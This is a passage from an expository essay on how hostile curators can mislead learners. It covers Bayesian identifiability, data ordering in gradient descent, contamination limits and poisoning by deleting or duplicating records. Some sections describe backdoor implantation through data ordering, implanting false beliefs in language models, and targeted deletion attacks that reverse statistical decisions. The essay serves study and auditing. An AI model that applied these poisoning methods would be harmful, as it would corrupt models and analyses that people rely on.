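In all these cases, the learner can't identify the state from the data. A stream with 80% *a* fits state A with a source that is right 80% of the time, and it fits state B equally well with a source that is wrong 80% of the time. The two hypotheses give every stream the same probability, so Doob's theorem guarantees only that the learner will find the share of *a*. The filtered coin has the same problem, because withheld tails and a biased coin can produce identical streams. Acemoglu and colleagues note that letting learners choose what to observe wouldn't help unless it restored identification. Three kinds of extra information can restore it, and their effects follow from the formula for the limit.

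The learner might check some of the source's other claims. Suppose she can check ten, and eight are right. A source with reliability 0.8 is 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely to produce that record as one with reliability 0.2. The first learner's limiting odds on A rise from 19 to about 78,000, and the second's from 1.5 to about 6,100. Both then give A a probability above 0.999, an agreement that no number of unchecked claims could produce. This works only if the source is as reliable on the disputed question as on the checkable ones, and a hostile curator has good reason to lie only where the learner can't check.

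Several independent sources also help. Each source whose signals are mostly *a* multiplies the first learner's odds on A by 19 and the second's by 1.5. Two such sources raise the first learner's probability of A to 0.997, and ten raise the second's to 0.98. Even if only six in ten sources are mostly right, the second learner's odds on the true state grow without limit, by about 8% per source on average. A learner who thinks most sources are mostly wrong will instead become certain of the wrong state.

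This works only if the sources are independent. Suppose the second learner thinks there is a 10% chance that one person controls all the sources and makes them all mostly right or all mostly wrong. Her confidence rises to 0.74 after four unanimous sources. Each further unanimous source then lowers it, because complete agreement increasingly suggests common control. Her confidence is 0.62 after ten sources and continues to fall towards 0.60, the level it would have reached after a single source. A curator who can open new accounts or copy a text to many websites can produce any number of sources under common control.

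Finally, the learner may know the provenance of the data, meaning where each item came from and how. If she knows the procedure well enough to know its error rate, the standard model applies again. Even labels that only identify the source help, because they let her group items by source. If an unlabelled stream mixes equal numbers of signals from a source that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time, half the signals are *a* whatever the state, so she learns nothing from them. With labels and a few checked claims, she can tell which source is usually wrong, reverse its signals, and learn from both.

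### What language models do with conflicting claims

Language models usually train on text from many sources without being told the source of each text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when such text contradicts itself. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He scored each model by dividing the probability it gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every error his generator could have made. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

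When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, its share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. He also compared different ways of choosing the false answer in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which false answer went with which problem.

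One exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, which left the correct share at 55.6%. Two experiments by Krestnikov also failed to support the idea that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress. Even so, the main contrast is what we would expect from the theory of unreliable sources, because a learner can detect random errors by their inconsistency but cannot tell from the data alone that a consistent false source is false.

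### Learning to trust a tag

Models can do better when the data contain a clue to the source. The clearest evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used a set of facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with random aliases, and trained an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

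1. The model saw definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions with answers about the same aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the second never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions.

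When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and call the differences small but significant. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first. The first-stage questions served as checkable facts, and the tag marked the source.

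The habit can also mislead the model. When the tags were right only half the time, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definitions. A curator could exploit this by building a record of accuracy and then inserting a few lies. Similarly, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could look reliable to a model because they support one another.

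It is unclear how far the effect extends. In the main set-up, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. It weakened when each training step used more examples and almost disappeared when each step used nearly the whole dataset, though the model's overall accuracy also fell. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, a result they could not explain. All their datasets were artificial.

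### Web addresses as provenance

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real source information at a larger scale. They put the source website's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens (word fragments) averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without the addresses needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

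The model also learned differences between sites. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Scrambled addresses also worked, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A learner needs at least this grouping to judge a source by its record. But these tests measure general performance, not whether the model favors the more reliable site when two sites contradict each other.

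Later work disagrees about which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. With web addresses, 60 billion tokens achieved as much as 100 billion without them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels can help if they are fine-grained enough. Labels may also have drawbacks. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short extract.

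### Knowing that a source is bad and acting on it

Developers can also train a model to trust a label outright. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe whatever appears inside a special tag. When tested on false claims from two public datasets (for example, that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable), the models treated 74% to 100% of them as true without citing the prompt.

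Consistent false documents can also implant a belief that survives a warning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model used most such claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them even when the prompt included a warning that its training had included something false. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were more fragile, and the model's internal representations of them differed from those of genuine knowledge.

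Models also accept claims too readily from documents in their prompts. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a question whose answer appeared only in an untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction or an anonymous manifesto. They instructed the models to ignore dubious sources and, if necessary, answer "I don't know". Every model they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the claims from the worst sources almost every time, even though all of them could correctly identify the better sources. The models did much better when the prompt also contained a reliable document that contradicted the dubious one, and those that reason step by step before answering did best.

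## Whether the order of the data matters

A Bayesian learner who treats coin flips as exchangeable ends with the same beliefs whatever order she sees them in. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, each head multiplies the likelihood by θ and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ, so any sequence of n flips with k heads has likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If a curator has 600 heads and 400 tails and sends them all, in any order, a learner who starts with a uniform prior will put the probability of heads on the next flip at 601/1,002, or about 0.60.

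The curator can still mislead her before she has seen all the flips. If all the heads come first, her forecast after 600 flips is 601/602. A curator who stopped there would do real harm because this curator looked at all the flips before sorting them, unlike one who stops at a convenient moment without knowing the next flip.

If the supply of data is endless, the curator can always hold some back. Suppose she flips a fair coin repeatedly and reports two heads, then one tail, in a repeating pattern, saving the surplus tails for later. She eventually reports every tail, but the backlog keeps growing, and the learner's estimate of the probability of heads tends to 2/3. Discarding half the tails would lead to the same estimate.

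If a learner looks for patterns in the order of the data, a curator can manipulate her by rearranging it. Suppose she thinks each flip may depend on the one before, and has a uniform prior for the chance of a tail after a tail. In a random order, 600 heads and 400 tails switch between heads and tails about 480 times. If the curator puts all the heads first, they switch once. All 399 flips that follow a tail are then tails, so she expects another tail with probability 400/401.

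### A bound that holds for every stream

Some protection remains even if the curator may send any sequence at all. Suppose a learner has a countable list of hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for whole streams. Her own probability M(x) for a stream x is the average of theirs, weighted by her prior. If one hypothesis has prior weight w and gives the stream probability μ(x), it contributes w × μ(x) to this average, and the other contributions can't be negative. So

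M(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore −ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side of the second inequality is the learner's total log loss. Her loss on each observation is −ln of the probability she gave it just beforehand. These probabilities multiply to M(x), so the losses add up to −ln M(x). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof. On any stream of any length, her total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln(1/w). For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000, the limit is 6.9, which over 10,000 observations is an average of less than 0.0007 per observation.

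The bound is strongest when some hypothesis predicts the stream with certainty and so has no loss. Whenever the learner gives the next observation a probability of one half or less, the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If that hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1,000, this can happen at most nine times, however long the stream is.

A similar bound holds under a uniform prior, even though no single bias has positive weight. The learner assigns a particular sequence of n flips with k heads a probability of 1/((n + 1)C), where C is the number of such sequences. Her total loss therefore exceeds that of any fixed bias, even one chosen in hindsight, by at most ln(n + 1), which is about 13.8 after a million flips.

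These bounds compare the learner only with her own hypotheses, which may all be poor. If a learner is sure that a coin's bias is 0.4 or 0.6 and thinks both equally likely, her total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 0.69. But if half the reports are heads, both hypotheses lose about 0.02 more per flip than a forecast of one half, and the learner does too in the long run.

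The bounds also cover only the data that the learner sees. When a curator hides half the tails of a coin with bias 0.6, a learner with a uniform prior loses at most 6.9 more over 1,000 reports than someone who forecasts 0.75 throughout. But this bound doesn't count the loss she would have if she used 0.75 to forecast every flip, including the hidden ones, which would be about 0.054 more per flip than that of someone who knew the true bias.

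### A sequence built to defeat the learner

Ideally, a learner's list of hypotheses would be so broad that no curator could find a pattern outside it. There are only countably many computer programs, so a prior can give some weight to every probability distribution that a program can calculate. Sterkenburg calls the resulting learner universally reliable for computable patterns. On any sequence a program could print, it would give the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less only finitely many times.

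No program can carry out this learner's calculations, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. As Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs it, Putnam set two conditions for an ideal method:

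- For any pattern that a program can generate, the method eventually gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, and continues to do so.
- A program can carry out the method.

The two conditions contradict each other. For any learner that satisfies the second, a curator can run the learner's program before each flip to find its probability for heads, then send tails if that probability is above one half and heads otherwise. The learner never gives the actual next flip a probability above one half, even though a program can generate the whole sequence by running the learner and applying this rule.

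If the learner has a uniform prior over coin biases, the procedure produces flips that alternate between heads and tails forever, and she never notices the pattern. Her first forecast for heads is 1/2, so the curator sends heads. The forecast rises to 2/3, so the curator sends tails, which brings it back to 1/2.

Adding the alternating pattern to the learner's prior doesn't protect her from the curator. Suppose she gives a 1% probability to strict alternation starting with heads. Her first forecast for heads is now 0.505, so the curator starts with tails, which refutes the new hypothesis. The curator then sends heads, and from the third flip on the flips alternate as before, beginning with heads. If the learner has a longer list of hypotheses, the curator needs a more complicated sequence, but one always exists. This is consistent with the log-loss bound, because the rule behind the sequence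 is never on the learner's list.

Carnap replied that no physicist would take seriously some of Putnam's patterns, such as a property that appears exactly at the prime-numbered positions. He would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This answer is reasonable for physics, where nobody chooses the data to defeat the physicist, but it doesn't help against a hostile curator.

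Putnam thought scientists escape the problem because they propose new theories as they go and use the first proposed theory that fits the data so far. This method finds any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general scheme with a particular method. Once we specify which theories the scientist will propose and when, the same argument works against the scientist. A Bayesian who may add hypotheses later is in the same position.

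Ray Solomonoff proposed another solution in 1964, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. It weakens the second condition, requiring only that a program approximate the learner's probabilities for whole sequences from below, even if it can't compute how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg argues that this fails too, because a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio lacks even this weaker form of computability.

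### Which questions allow learning

A curator who chooses only the questions, and answers each one truthfully, has less power than Putnam's, who chooses the answers. Hanneke (2017) studies this case in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*. A learner sees questions with their correct answers and has to predict the answers to later questions. Learning is universal if her average error goes to zero whatever rule determines the answers. Hanneke asks which streams of questions make universal learning possible.

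Suppose the questions are the whole numbers in order (1, 2, 3 and so on), and an arbitrary rule assigns yes or no to each. Every question is new, and past answers don't help predict the next one, so no learner can succeed.

Hanneke's condition excludes such streams. It applies to every sequence of sets of questions in which each set is contained in the one before and no question belongs to all of them. The long-run share of the stream that falls in the k-th set must shrink to zero as k grows. The stream in the example fails this test when the k-th set contains all numbers from k upwards, because no number belongs to every set but the long-run share in each set is 100%. Independent draws from a fixed distribution always meet the condition, as does any stream in which the frequency of every kind of question approaches a fixed value.

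Hanneke proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient if the learner gets answers only during an initial training period. If she learns the correct answer after every prediction, a weaker condition is enough. Suppose question 1 appears once in the stream, question 2 twice, question 3 four times, doubling each time. However long the training period is, almost all later questions will be new, so the condition fails. But a learner who keeps getting answers can memorize each one, so she makes at most 20 mistakes in the first million questions.

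For this setting, Hanneke found another necessary condition. However we divide the possible questions into countably many regions, the number of regions the stream has visited must grow more slowly than the number of questions asked. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that this condition is also sufficient when errors have a maximum size, which solved a problem for which Hanneke had offered $1,000. Blanchard also found a single method that succeeds on every stream where success is possible. It copies the answer to the most similar earlier question, but deletes an example after using it twice. Without the deletions, the method can fail because one misleading example may repeatedly be the closest match.

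A curator can therefore prevent learning without lying if she keeps moving to new subjects fast enough. The learner also can't rule this out in advance. Hanneke proved that when there are infinitely many possible questions, no statistical test of the data stream can reliably determine whether it permits universal learning.

### Why gradient descent depends on order

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. SGD changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, then moves on to the next batch. The order of the examples generally affects the result, unlike with Bayes' rule on exchangeable data.

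A network with one parameter is enough to show why. The parameter estimates the share of heads in a series of coin flips. It starts at 0.5, and each flip (1 for heads, 0 for tails) moves it halfway towards the observed value. This is SGD with a step size of 0.5 on half the squared error.

- A 1 followed by a 0 moves the estimate to 0.75 and then to 0.375.
- A 0 followed by a 1 moves it to 0.25 and then to 0.625.

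Later flips count for more because each step shrinks the influence of everything before it. A smaller step size makes that influence shrink more slowly, but it still shrinks. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate ends at 0.018 if the curator presents 600 heads and then 400 tails, and at 0.998 if the tails come first. The Bayesian learner ends at 0.60 in both cases.

The difference disappears if the steps shrink as they do in a running average. With a step size of 1/2 for the first flip and 1/3 for the second, both orders return the forecast to 0.5. Steps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on give exactly the forecasts of a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior.

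Shrinking steps don't solve the problem for a real network. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, explains that each update changes the point at which SGD calculates the next one. For two successive batches, the main part of the result that depends on order is

(step size)² × (curvature of the later batch's error) × (gradient of the earlier batch's error),

where the gradient is the slope of the error and the curvature is how fast that slope changes. In the example with one parameter, the slope for a 1 is −0.5 and the curvature is 1, so a 1 followed by a 0 gives a term of 0.25 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.125, exactly the distance from 0.5 to 0.375. If the error has a single lowest point, suitable training reaches it in any order. A large network's error has many low points, and early batches can influence which one the network approaches.

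Developers usually shuffle the data, so these terms point in varying directions and largely cancel. LeDoux tested the effect of order by training a small network on 0.3% of the possible problems in arithmetic modulo 9,973. When the examples were reshuffled before every pass through the data, the network got 0.30% of unseen problems right after 5,000 passes. When the same examples came in the same order on every pass, it reached 99.5%, after 487 passes with one order and 659 with another. One of these two orders was a random shuffle, made once and reused. A third fixed order prevented the network from learning at all.

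This result comes from one artificial task and depends on repeating the same data order hundreds of times, whereas developers of large language models typically train on most of their text only once.

### Damage from order alone

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) were the first to show, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, that a hostile order can damage training even if every example is genuine. An image classifier trained on data in random order was right 90.5% of the time on a standard test with ten categories. When the researchers changed only the order of the batches, its accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When they also changed which examples shared a batch, its best accuracy was between 26% and 31%. Those best scores came from the first pass through the data, before the manipulation began. Afterwards, the classifier did little better than guessing.

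The damage varied with the task. Reordering batches made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles, whose accuracy stayed at about 91%. Regrouping the articles lowered it to between 57% and 89%, depending on the order.

Shumailov and colleagues also implanted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. They used only genuine images with correct labels. With access to the model, the trigger worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for a conventional attack that alters the training images. Without access, it worked 68% of the time.

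Such an attacker has to control the software or hardware that feeds data to the model during training. Someone who publishes web pages does not have that control. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack. The experiments used small networks, so they don't establish how well the methods would work on a large language model.

### Sorted text in language models

Honest developers also choose the order of their training data. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, mention that the developers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two families of language models, changed the mix of text during training. OLMo 2's developers gave high-quality sources more weight in a later stage.

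To isolate the effect of order, Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens of text in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by how common their words are, how early in life people learn those words, or how varied the verbs are. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with two further runs at 1 billion.

A statistical analysis of the smallest models' parameters showed that they went through the same sequence of training phases whatever the order of the data, though the time spent in each phase differed. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the final layer deteriorated late in training when the data was in random order, but not when it was sorted. This difference had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters.

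Some skills depended on the order. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, though not at 410 million parameters. Reversing that order removed much of the advantage. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when the models saw each source, so the words themselves may not have caused these effects. For example, the frequency order put much of the computer code early.

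Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models to test whether it helps to go from easy text to hard. In their headline result, models trained on sorted data matched the random baseline in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Some of their methods changed the proportions of easy and hard text as well as the order. In the clearest test, models with 500 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens in different orders. Most sorted orders were ahead for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but by the end the models had converged or were only slightly better than the baseline. Starting with sorted text then switching to random order produced more lasting gains, of up to 3.5%.

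These studies suggest that moderate changes in data order affect the course of training more than the final model. But they measure general skills rather than beliefs about disputed facts, and their largest models are small by current standards. Order also matters within a single prompt. *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3's accuracy varied by tens of percentage points depending on the order of the examples it was given.

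### Traces of when a model learned something

An exchangeable Bayesian learner keeps no record of the order of its data, but Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that language models do.

The researchers trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another, again using random aliases. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed questions about the aliases. From these activations, a simple classifier could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases left out of the classifier's training. When the model was instead trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, the classifier did no better than chance.

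The record mainly reflects how recently the model saw the material. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, that set's aliases moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The record also persisted after the model made 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together. The classifier could still tell the first set from the last 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

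The model could also learn to use this information. After further training in a two-stage version of the experiment, it correctly identified which stage an alias came from for about 80% of new aliases. The researchers don't claim that models use the record in ordinary operation. If models did, they might treat a recently inserted claim differently from an older one, whatever the evidence for each. All the experiments added training to existing models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the same record forms when a model is trained from scratch.

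### Lasting effects of early data

Early data can also make later data harder to learn. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) call this primacy bias. In one experiment, they trained small image classifiers on images with random labels, then for much longer on images with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks trained on correct labels from the start, even though they had largely forgotten the random labels. The gap almost vanished in the widest networks.

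They then trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model's data was either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of the training steps used English and the rest used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that began with an alternative were worse at predicting English at the end. Larger models also received more data, so this experiment doesn't show whether size alone would remove the effect.

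The comparison doesn't isolate order either. Models that began with English spent 87.5% of their training steps on it, while the others spent only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for training largely to converge, which should make this difference matter less. A cleaner test would give both groups the same text and vary only the order, as Elgaar and Amiri did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used *Pythia* models of 160 million parameters to compare runs that differed only in their starting parameters with runs that differed only in data order. Data order may have had a somewhat larger effect than starting parameters on which kinds of text contributed most to learning, but the broad pattern was similar in both.

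## How far a corrupted share of the data can move beliefs

A curator who can falsify some records, rather than only reorder genuine ones, can do damage that extra data will not reduce, as long as the false records grow in proportion to the rest. The size of the damage depends on the contamination share, the fraction of the data that a hostile curator controls.

Suppose a curator flips a fair coin, picks 5% of the records at random and replaces them with heads. The stream is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 52.5% heads. A learner who treats every record as a real flip settles on a bias of 0.525, the hypothesis nearest to the stream in KL divergence. As data accumulate, her error stays at 0.025 while her posterior narrows, so she grows more certain of the wrong value. After 100 records the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the true value of 0.5 still looks plausible to her. After 10,000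 records the true value is five standard deviations away, and after a million it is 50.

A learner who knows that 5% of the records may be false can do better by reporting an interval. If the false records contain a share z of heads and the coin's bias is θ, then

0.525 = 0.95 × θ + 0.05 × z.

The bias θ is 0.500 if all the false records are heads and 0.553 if they are all tails, so she should report approximately that range. With a million records, chance variation adds only about 0.001 at each end. More records would reduce that 0.001 but not the rest of the range.

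Peter Huber introduced this model of bad data in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the stream comes from the distribution of interest, and the remaining share ε comes from a distribution unknown to the learner. A curator who can choose which records to overwrite has more power, because she can overwrite only tails and raise the share of heads to 55%. A learner who sees 52.5% heads and fears such a curator has to allow for any bias from 0.475 to 0.575.

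### Two truths behind the same stream

The interval arises because different truths can produce the same data once a curator has corrupted part of it. A fair coin with 5% planted heads and a coin of bias 0.553 with 5% planted tails produce streams with the same distribution, so no method can tell them apart. In Huber's model, a curator who controls a share ε of the data can make any two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). This limit is 0.053 when the share is 5%. It reaches 1, the maximum distance, when the share is one half, and the curator can then do this for any pair of distributions.

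The same limit applies to programs that learn to answer yes-or-no questions from examples. In the malicious-noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an attacker replaces each example with probability η, making up both the question and the answer. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate of e if η is e/(1 + e) or higher. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains this theorem.

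Suppose two candidate rules agree on everything except one yes-or-no question, which makes up a share e of the honest examples. The attacker sends only that question, always with the wrong answer. If the corrupted share η of the data is e/(1 + e), honest copies of the question make up (1 − η) × e of the stream, which equals η, so there are as many honest copies as false ones. The learner sees "yes" and "no" equally often whichever rule is right, so it can't tell from the data which one is.

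If she has to commit to one answer, she gets the question wrong under one of the two rules, so her worst-case error is η/(1 − η), the same expression as for the coin. She can halve this error by answering such questions at random. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the halved limit with a reasonable number of examples, whereas an earlier method needed more examples than there are possible questions. Textbook versions of the theorem differ depending on whether the learner may answer at random. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as 2e/(1 + 2e), which is correct for learners who may.

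### An attacker who knows the question

These limits are roughly proportional to the contamination share when that share is small. For example, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1%. But that rate is an average over all questions, and an attacker may care about only one. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who wants the bank's program to approve his application. In the paper's model, the attacker sees the training data and the question the learner will face, then replaces up to a share η of the examples.

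The best achievable error is then provably within a constant factor of dη, where d is the VC dimension of the rules the learner considers. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which the rules allow every possible combination of answers. When it is larger, the answers to some questions reveal less about the answers to others.

Suppose there are ten rare questions with unrelated answers, and each makes up 0.2% of the data. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can falsify half of the examples of one question, so the learner can only guess its answer and will be wrong half the time. If the attacker has to choose a question in advance, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the learner's overall error rate. If he knows which question the learner will be asked, he can target whichever rare question it is. The ten together make up 2% of all questions, so the error rate rises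 by 1 percentage point, ten times as much.

This result assumes that some rule in the learner's list is always right. Without that assumption, a targeted attack can do far more harm. For example, a learner might see a million flips of a fair coin and predict one more flip by going with the majority. The number of heads usually falls within 1,500 of half a million, so an attacker who knows how the extra flip landed can almost always make the majority disagree with it by changing at most 0.15% of the records. The learner's prediction is then almost always wrong, even though her estimate of the probability of heads moves by at most 0.0015.

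Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness removes most of it. The paper's learner picks a rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially with the number of errors each rule makes on the data. In the coin problem, the learner's chance of predicting heads then rises gradually as the share of heads passes one half, so a small change in the data changes it only slightly. The attack adds an error of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. For the coin, with a share of 0.15%, this error is on the order of four percentage points. A learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before changing the data.

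### Steering a posterior with true records

A curator can move a posterior without adding false records. If she deletes 50,000 tails from a million flips of a fair coin, 52.6% of the remaining flips are heads, slightly more than if she had planted heads in 5% of the records. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, turned this into a general attack, which Naveiro and Caballero later called posterior attraction. The attacker chooses a target posterior, then deletes or duplicates true records to bring the learner's posterior as close to it as possible.

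The attack gives each record a whole-number weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if he leaves it alone and 2 if he duplicates it. The learner's posterior becomes

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × P(x₂ | θ)^w₂ × …

A budget limits the total number of changes. To find good weights, the attacker compares each record's average log-likelihood under the current posterior with its average under the target. The attacker then considers deleting records that the current posterior explains better and duplicating those that the target explains better. To estimate both averages, the attacker needs only random samples from the two posteriors, so the attack works on almost any model a statistician can fit. If the weights could be fractions, the problem would have no misleading local optima, so the attacker can solve that version first and round the result.

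Carreau and colleagues applied the attack to a randomised trial of microcredit among 16,560 Mexican businesses. With the original data, the posterior mean for the effect on profits was −4.71, and the 95% interval extended slightly above zero. Changes to 20 records, 0.12% of the data, moved the mean to 6.28 and the interval to between 0.02 and 12.43. A policymaker who saw only the altered data would probably conclude that microcredit raises profits.

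Changing 20 of 16,560 coin flips from tails to heads could not have had such an effect, because it would raise the share of heads by only 0.12 percentage points. Profits have no fixed upper limit, so one business with an extreme result can move an average a long way. In simulations, Carreau and colleagues found that outliers strongly affect how well the attack works, so noisy datasets are easier to manipulate.

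The attack can also be selective. In data on 404 houses, changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room on price from 3.2 to 0.8 but left the estimated effect of a house's age almost unchanged. The attack changed similar records under two different priors, which suggests that an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the learner's prior.

### How few deletions change a decision

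An attacker usually cares less about the whole posterior than about the decision someone will base on it. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) therefore lets the attacker target just a few averages, such as the difference in expected cost between two actions. Its main example uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether to order work costing 2,000 to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should order the work.

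Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data and none of them in Lake County, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. The model assumes that counties resemble each other, so deletions elsewhere change its prediction for Lake County, and an inspector who checked only the local records would find nothing missing. But the researchers chose Lake County because the decision there was already fairly close.

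A firmer conclusion took more deletions to undermine. In 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples (13%) reduced the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted samples were spread along the river and included more than the obvious outliers. Deleting the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for the flooding effect was much less effective.

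The attacker in these experiments knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, which few outsiders would. An honest analyst does know them and can run the same calculation as an audit. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the simplest version of their attack nearly coincides with an existing robustness test by Broderick, Giordano and Meager, which measures how few records an analyst would have to drop to change a conclusion. An analyst who finds that seven homes determine the decision can examine those seven, or report that the decision is fragile. These search methods are approximate, so a small set of decisive records may exist even if they find none.

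### Whether consistency and robustness conflict

All the attacks so far change the data, but a separate debate concerns small changes to the model. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) argued in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that, for any amount of data, arbitrarily small changes to a model (measured in total variation) can move the posterior average of a quantity almost anywhere in that quantity's range.

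Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, showed how a tiny change to a model can greatly change its conclusion. Their example has four measurements: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the average measurement, and the posterior mean of θ is 0.26. They then cut notches in the probability curve for every θ below 0.99, at exactly the four observed points. The notches can be so narrow that the total variation distance between the original and altered curves is negligible, but each of these values of θ now gives the data probability zero. This leaves only values above 0.99, so the posterior mean is also above 0.99. Yet if θ were 0.99, the chance of four measurements of 0.40 or less would be about 10⁻³⁸.

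Wallstrom and Higdon reply that nobody could have placed the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards. Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto, made a related criticism in his review of a later paper by Owhadi and Scovel. He argued that real measurements have limited precision, so every real statistical problem is finite, and a result that depends on infinitely fine detail may have little bearing on practice. He also thought that the set of priors they allowed might be too large. These replies seem right for a learner who fixes her model in advance.

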